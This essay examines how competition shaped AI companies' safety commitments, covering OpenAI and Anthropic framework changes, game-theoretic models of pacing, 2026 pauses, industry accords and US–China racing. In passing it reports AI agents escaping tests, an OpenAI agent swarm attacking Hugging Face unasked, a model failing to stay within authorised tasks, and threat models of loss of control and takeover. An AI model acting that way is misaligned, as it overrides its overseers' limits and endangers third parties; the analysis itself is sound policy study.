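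OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical. It allowed the company to release only systems that rated medium or lower once precautions were in place, and to continue developing only those that rated high or lower. OpenAI restated both rules in February 2025 in an account of its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025) and replaced them two months later.

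The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the release of a system with "High" capability in a dangerous area. A system with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. This is not clearly weaker than the old rule, which also let OpenAI release a dangerous system if precautions lowered its rating. Both versions depend largely on the company's judgment. An internal safety group now assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

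The new part concerns competitors. Suppose that another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not use comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in the same area, on three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
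- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

When OpenAI announced the update, it listed the clause among the changes and explained it as a response to shifts in the field. Critics immediately attacked it, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI (Fortune, 2025). In 80,000 Hours' summary of the clause, OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does. That summary omits the conditions, which rule out some of what critics fear. Under the clause, OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards because of a rumour, lower them secretly, or make them weaker than the rival's.

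But the first condition protects less than it appears to. Once a rival has released a dangerous system without safeguards, one more such system adds less to the total risk, so the condition is easiest to meet when the rival has been most reckless. For a similar reason, the expected catastrophe has no effect on the decision in Tan's model. The third condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the worst developer's, but if every careful company adopted the clause, all of them could weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than the worst developer's.

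A less noticed passage has a similar effect. When OpenAI's safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from dangerous systems that other companies have already released. Competitors' conduct is therefore a routine factor in the decision, and OpenAI doesn't have to acknowledge it publicly unless it makes a formal adjustment.

In the update, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger under the framework, arguing that it called for remedies at the level of society. But it made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own, because of the risk that AI capabilities would accelerate rapidly and in a way that was hard to follow.

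### How Anthropic's pledge to pause became conditional

Anthropic's change went further. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stricter precautions than the one below. If Anthropic could not meet the requirements for a level in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

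At that time Anthropic refused to treat competition as a reason to loosen its restrictions. It judged a system's danger by comparison with a world without other advanced AI systems, explaining in a footnote that this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". It would loosen the restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on the way to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

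Thirteen months later Anthropic reversed its position on competitors. Under a footnote in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent precautions, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The same footnote appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May and still contained a promise to pause training if security was inadequate. When Semafor and other outlets reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, they were describing the last step of a change that began in 2024.

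In that last step, version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do whatever others did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable system:

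| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has such a system, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Yes, until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a system can make a strong case for safety | Yes, until it matches their precautions |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
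| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No |

The last row is an inference from what the other three leave out, and it covers the case described in premise 1. Anthropic's rule is to let its precautions depend on the size of its lead, as the front-runner does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and the first two promises apply only when the evidence is strong.

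Anthropic's promises are firmest for dangers it has already learned to manage. If a system could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company will maintain or improve its existing protections. The policy is much looser about systems that could double the pace of AI progress. For these, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, with at least one outside reviewer for its reports. It does not make finishing this work a condition for continuing, and it says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

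Anthropic did take on new duties. It must now publish a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months, set public safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it did not promise to do so, and rivals cannot tell from this whether it will hold back. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), issued in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

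### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve safety. He describes several mechanisms for this "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies can adopt safety techniques that others publish, responsible practices attract talented staff, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

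Amodei concedes that commercial pressure towards less safety is "very real", so he does not deny premise 1 outright. He claims that there is also pressure towards more safety, and that a company can strengthen it. Frontier safety frameworks are the best test of this claim, because Anthropic published the first one and intended other companies to copy it.

The first steps went as Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic (2023) announced its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's framework followed three months later, as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) takes credit for encouraging both, and adds that some companies have also installed filters similar to its own, meant to block help with biological weapons.

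But Anthropic was only one influence. It had based its policy on an approach developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI systems and is now called METR. The British government was also advocating such policies in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 many companies promised governments that they would publish them. A company might have written one to please officials even if no applicant had asked about it.

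The later part of the sequence is less favorable to the hypothesis. Anthropic introduced its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI introduced one six months later. If imitation explains how the frameworks spread, it may also explain how the exception did. The dates alone do not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic. OpenAI's version was also stricter in some ways, since Anthropic could act when a rival was only about to cross a threshold and did not promise to stay above the rival's standard.

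Companies have kept the safety measures that burden them least. They still publish frameworks, test for dangerous abilities and report on their safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI policy, credits the frameworks with serving as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI has since published a separate document to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. Anthropic found that it could put the precautions for its third safety level in place at reasonable cost, and kept them. The promise to stop, which could make a company fall behind in the race, became conditional. This pattern is consistent with competition leading companies to strengthen the precautions that are easy to adopt while weakening those that could set them back.

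It also fits the recruitment mechanism, which can work only on what applicants and customers notice. Outside grades could show them more of a company's practices. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade AI companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly worse. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more intelligent than people. The institute campaigns on these risks, so its standards are demanding, but the gaps between companies are informative even to someone who would grade more generously. More than two years after the first framework appeared, the influence of the better companies had not brought the weaker ones close to their level.

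Amodei's evidence about recruitment is anecdotal, he has an interest in the result, and he does not list which practices other companies adopted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that applicants who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter. Staff can also leave, as Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives".

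Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to go faster as well as to be safer. Amodei admits that a company has more influence on others' safety practices when it leads, and that leading accelerates the whole field. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how good the copied practices are. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If he is right, the extra speed does more harm than the better practices do good.

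### Is competition the cause?

The best evidence that competition lowered safety commitments is that the companies gave it as a reason. OpenAI's clause takes effect only when a rival is careless, and Anthropic promises to delay if it is well ahead but not if the race is close. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a race that it expected. This is still the effect described in premise 1, because the prospect of a challenge is also enough to make a front-runner less careful in the models.

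Anthropic also had other reasons. Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, though the company could not show that they were actually dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. American politics had also turned against regulation. Some of the precautions Anthropic had in mind for later levels might have been impossible for one company to take alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

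A company without rivals would also have faced the ambiguity and the impossible security standard. But waiting for better tests and better security would only have delayed its income, whereas Anthropic also risked losing its place to a less careful competitor. Competition therefore made the other problems harder to solve honestly, even where it did not create them.

When AI companies say that competition keeps them from taking safety precautions, they may be making an excuse for pursuing revenue. One test is whether a company would welcome a law that imposed a costly precaution on its rivals too, as it should if competition were the only obstacle. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the AI companies, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI objected to something besides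 the disadvantage of being the only company audited. The test is not conclusive, because a state law might be badly drafted or not apply to foreign rivals. Axios also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who regards the lack of a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents as a big problem and wants it fixed.

Other influences also pushed companies towards more safety in the same years. New laws required them to publish safety frameworks, so the frameworks' survival is weak evidence that they would have survived an unregulated race. After AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls and paused some of their work, though the race was no less close. Beliefs changed as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to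 keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

A researcher trying to separate the effect of competition from these influences would need consistent measurements of each company's safety staff, safety computing power and testing time over several years, and an estimate of its lead. If the share of resources devoted to safety fell whenever the lead narrowed and recovered when it widened, competition would be the most likely explanation. The companies have most of this information but publish almost none of it, partly because they are competing. Anthropic and later OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have received less, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

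## Whether competing companies can hold back together

Anthropic says that it cannot commit to holding back alone while careless competitors carry on. Premise 2 goes further, since it holds that nobody can make all the developers hold back. There are four ways in which companies might do so:

- One company slows down whatever the others do.
- Companies slow down by tacit cooperation. They have no agreement, but each holds back because it expects the others to speed up if it does not.
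- Companies agree on a common limit.
- A law imposes a limit on all of them.

Restraint by one company does not refute premise 2, because its rivals can still race. Tacit cooperation, an agreement or a law would refute the premise if it covered every company able to build a self-improving system. The slowdown argument requires slowing only the companies that set the pace.

### Holding back without an agreement

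Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Their game has these rules:

- At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.
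- There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. When the more capable company is above it, there is a hazard of disaster, which may grow with the distance.
- A disaster ends both companies' profits for good.
- Until then, a company's profit grows at a rate *α* when it races and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* when its rival does.

Pacing in this game means advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold, which carries no risk. Suppose that a company's own racing adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's racing takes away 10% a year, and safety advances half as fast as the companies can. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The companies then face two comparisons:

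1. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace, they grow by 5%. Racing together is therefore worth 5 points of growth a year, and it pays better than pacing together unless the hazard is above 5% a year.
2. If the rival will race regardless, a company that is ahead can still remove the danger for a while by pacing until the rival catches up. This costs it half of its own 20% growth, so it is worth doing only if the hazard is above 10% a year.

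Below 5%, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone. Lasting cooperation is then impossible in the strategies that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between 5% and 10%, both are equilibria. Both companies would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In general, the lower limit is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper limit is (1 − *g*)*α*.

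In the middle range, the threat of a race can hold the companies to the better outcome. Each paces for as long as the other does, and if either breaks away, both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. A small difference in earnings may be enough to make a company race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead races from the start, although pacing alone until its rival caught up, and then racing, would earn it only about 1.5% less.

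In this game, unlike in Tan's model, greater danger makes cooperation easier because the companies can watch each other and respond. They ignore the harm a disaster would do to others, and considering that harm would make pacing easier still.

There are two reasons to be less hopeful. First, the limits rise with the profits from speed. If racing changed profits ten times as fast as in the example, the limits would be 50% and 100% a year, so companies in a booming market might race despite a danger that would frighten anyone else. Second, the companies must start in time. When safety is far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth, and the danger would continue during the wait.

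Faster safety research lowers both limits. If safety advanced at 90% of the companies' top speed instead of half, the limits would be 1% and 2% a year. On this account, the work that supporters of the safety-first argument recommend would make restraint more feasible, so they have less reason to treat safety research and restraint as alternatives.

### Why hidden progress undermines cooperation

The threat to race works only if each company can see what the other is doing. AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay before a company discovers its rival's progress.

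Suppose a company that develops safety first advances at half the speed of one that races. If one company secretly races for a year while its rival holds back, it gains a lead equal to half a year's progress at full speed. The rival starts to race when it finds out, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never catches up. The longer the rival takes to find out, the larger the lead and the more tempting it is to cheat.

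Continuing the example, suppose the companies discount future profits by 15% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to 4.7 years if the hazard is 7% a year, and up to about a year if it is 5.5%. If everything happened ten times as fast, including the growth of profits, these periods would shrink to under six months and about five weeks. If the hazard is below the lower limit, pacing can't survive any delay, however short, and if the hazard is high enough, pacing survives a delay of any length.

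Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy: outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees' and could tell others about its progress before it releases anything. Fudenberg and Koh's model probably understates the need for such people, because it assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its release. But in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though no one had asked them to.

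### What one company can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one company with a rule that binds every company. In the paper, three companies go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering part of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and the safety share stays at 5%.

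A company that puts more into capability research finishes earlier and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. It also makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Each company keeps slowing down until another month of delay is no longer worth the cost:

- Under a common rule, a month's delay costs the companies only the wait for their profits, which Gan puts at 0.25%. The delay doesn't affect anyone's chance of winning, and it reduces the danger from all three.
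- A company that slows down alone pays the same cost but reduces only its own third of the danger. For the delay to be worthwhile, it would have to remove three times as much hazard, the equivalent of 0.75%.
- It also gives its rivals a better chance of winning, which adds another 7.5%.

A racing company therefore demands about 33 times as large a reduction in hazard for each month of delay as the three would demand together. In symbols, the racing figure is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's figures, the model gives these results:

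| What the companies do | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down and the others respond | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and about 20 months | 57% |
| All follow the best rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow the best rule of any length | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

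The last figure would be about 4% if the rule also made every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety.

Gan concludes that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule would, only 27% of the reduction. But a fall from 75% to 57% is still large for one company out of three. The rivals also slow down a little because they have one fewer serious competitor, although Gan shows that they might speed up if the prize were smaller. The larger obstacle is that the careful company's chance of winning falls from a third to about 1%, by Gan's formula.

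The common rule is also stricter than the word "pacing" suggests, because a research share of 0.06% is almost a standstill at first. The companies finish in as little as 69 months only because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies it by about 2,900 over the period. The rule that allows a year's delay is closer to what executives have proposed, and it leaves the chance of catastrophe at nearly one in two.

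Gan's inputs are assumptions, not measurements. He took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and then set the value of a head start so that they would choose to. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would help if companies raced this fast and his other assumptions held, but it cannot show that they do race this fast. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

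In Gan's model, companies respond to lower danger by racing faster, which complicates the safety-first argument. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Fudenberg and Koh found the opposite tendency, with faster safety progress favouring restraint. The companies in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot hold back in return for a rival's restraint. Which model is the better guide depends on whether real companies respond to one another in that way.

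### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. They were asking for the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic held back several pieces of work:

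| What the company held back | For how long | Stated reason | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release (August) | Two weeks; its largest planned training run waited until 28 August | Tighter security after the attack on Hugging Face | Release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| Anthropic: its riskier training exercises and outside tests of hacking ability (August) | Several weeks for the training | Better alignment and security | Release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
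| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | Until it was confident of additional safeguards | Safety and security work | Work on less capable models, which the pause did not cover |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date | It did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | GPT-6 Astra had already come out |
| Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model, planned for November | At least six weeks, until January | Protection against theft, and better alignment | Release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
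| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models (announced 30 November) | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Prevention of misuse | Research on them, within a 14-day limit described below |

The companies announced most of these measures themselves. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the cancelled release in September.

These decisions are evidence against the strongest form of premise 2, that competition rules out any restraint that would put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, he calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

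The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence of tacit cooperation. Each company gave reasons concerning its own systems and security, and neither said it was slowing down because the other had. Google did not visibly slow down. By Freedom Bunker's count, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been holding back only as long as everyone else did, those releases should have ended their restraint, yet Anthropic announced its delay afterwards. However, releases are an imperfect guide to whether Google had slowed down, because it might have trained those models months earlier.

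Outsiders also cannot tell how much the companies slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see it start. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The blogger believes there was some delay, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but he thinks Anthropic sacrificed little. Its products for the season arrived on schedule, and its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

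Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei wrote that the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. This is better evidence of a sacrifice than the winter delay, because the company gave up sales of a finished product.

Holding back a release is different from slowing development, and it can make cooperation harder. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse, but rivals would also go longer without seeing what a company has, which makes racing more tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

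### Agreements and common limits

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

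His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too.

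This exchange looks more like cooperation than the pauses do, since one company acted first and a rival matched it within days. Letting in evaluators is also a useful step, because companies need to see one another's progress before they can rely on one another to hold back. But it is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and the companies have given evaluators less access than they promised.

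The broadest agreement so far has the same limitation. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company is to have four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
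- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Its audits might lead companies to put more of their effort into safety. If that share rose from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would race faster. That is a larger gain than one company's restraint brings, so an agreement that ignores speed could still be worth having, although it would leave most of the danger in place.

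The companies are also cooperating on a narrower technical matter, though this work does not slow any of them down. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* mentions that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

A limit on speed needs something to measure, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity. It reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values are better. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that on OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further large changes at about 0.68 to 0.70.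 Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing shared limits until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Publishing these numbers reveals some of a company's hidden progress, and OpenAI published them even though doing so helped competitors. But the test uses OpenAI's private code, so outsiders cannot check the results or compare them with those other companies get on their own data. Pachocki also acknowledges that reasoning step by step before answering makes a model more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

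On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for shared standards. The first would limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold of capability. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

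OpenAI says it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which is the problem Fudenberg and Koh describe. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people does little to solve it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal does not set an initial limit, say who would verify compliance or specify consequences for a company that breaks the rules. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise of this kind would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

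### Amodei's case for pacing by law

In a second essay published the same day, Amodei writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he also wants the law to slow development, so he accepts something like premise 2 for a pause but rejects it for pacing.

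He proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier development more generally. According to Diario TI, public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. OpenAI's proposal relies instead on agreement between companies.

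The speed limit would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a successor. People would use the time to study the model, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones, although it may use it for safety work during that time.

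The rule would guard against a sudden acceleration in AI research more than it would slow present progress. If each model must help to build the next and training takes no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 rounds of improvement in a year, while a 90-day wait would allow only four. But if each round takes a year anyway, and researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, the rule might hardly slow them down.

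A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a much more capable model. It could also describe capability research as safety work. Tech Trenches raises this second problem with Anthropic's 14-day rule, because Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposal but thinks Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei wouldn't, then feasibility isn't his real objection. A law that could make every American company wait 90 days could presumably make them wait longer, so the claim that a pause is infeasible seems to apply only to countries outside the law's reach.

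### Antitrust, enforcement and self-interest

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they offer, and a agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like that kind of deal. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The White House Accord does not address speed, but it commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even this may raise antitrust concerns.

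Gan replies that US law already treats some cooperation leniently. The Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Safety and pacing standards also differ from agreements on prices or output, although Gan does not claim that an exemption for them would be harmless. Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty, since companies that obey a legal speed limit have not conspired to create it. The objection is therefore stronger against private agreements than against laws. But companies may need the agreements first, because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly, as Amodei says in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

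Enforcement is a problem for both. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts that they would stop a company determined to get around them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own policy, so companies can give regulators one document and work from another. Evaluators inside the company could catch this if they have enough access and somebody can act on what they report. A fine that a company could easily afford would not be enough, because in Gan's model the temptation to speed up is greatest when everyone else is obeying a strict rule.

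Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh mention the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that regulation could mainly protect established firms. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues in the Freedom Bunker article that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop an AI system. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other critics think the first essay was marketing for Anthropic's stock market listing.

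Some details of Amodei's proposal count against this suspicion. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, whereas a company looking for protection would want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. The waiting period would apply to much more capable new models, so it would not directly burden a newcomer still far behind.

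But the leaders would also benefit because, if everyone waits equally long, a company that is ahead stays ahead without having to take risks. In Gan's model, excluding newcomers would also reduce the danger. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. The model leaves out higher prices and the concentration of power, so a closed market could still be worse overall. But the results show that a rule can both serve the established companies and make the race safer, so proof of self-interest would not settle whether the rule is a good one.

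Whether American companies will face such a law is uncertain. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) reports that he has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. The Democrats' victories in the November elections make a new attempt at safety legislation more likely, but also make a conflict with the president likely. The law would have to be strict enough to matter and still gain enough support to pass, and the strongest argument against a strict law is that Chinese developers would not have to obey it.

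## Whether rival states can hold back

No government has the authority to make both American and Chinese developers hold back, so premise 2 is more plausible for states than for companies. The United States could still slow down alone if its lead were long enough, or the two countries could agree to slow down together.

### The case that restraint fails

The argument for racing begins with the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race but first set out the reasoning behind it. Supporters expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate every other state. A country that held back while its rival carried on might lose its independence for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with the following payoffs to a country, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

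| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer the 3 each they get if both hold back to the 2 each they get if both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something changes the payoffs.

The two governments also have little reason to trust each other's motives. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also urged the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua interprets such calls as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from catching up. He predicts that no American company will really slow down.

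Even governments that wanted an agreement would struggle to verify compliance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of its abilities are also often wrong, and progress in algorithms is even harder to observe. A small team could find a better training method in secret, and its country could then build a more capable system with the chips it had already declared.

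### When the prize is also a threat

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Three dangers follow:

- **War.** A country that expects to end up at its rival's mercy has a reason to attack the rival's data centres before the system is finished. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps pace, and if they can't, it has more reason to attack.
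- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. To outrun every rival it would have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American victory might therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

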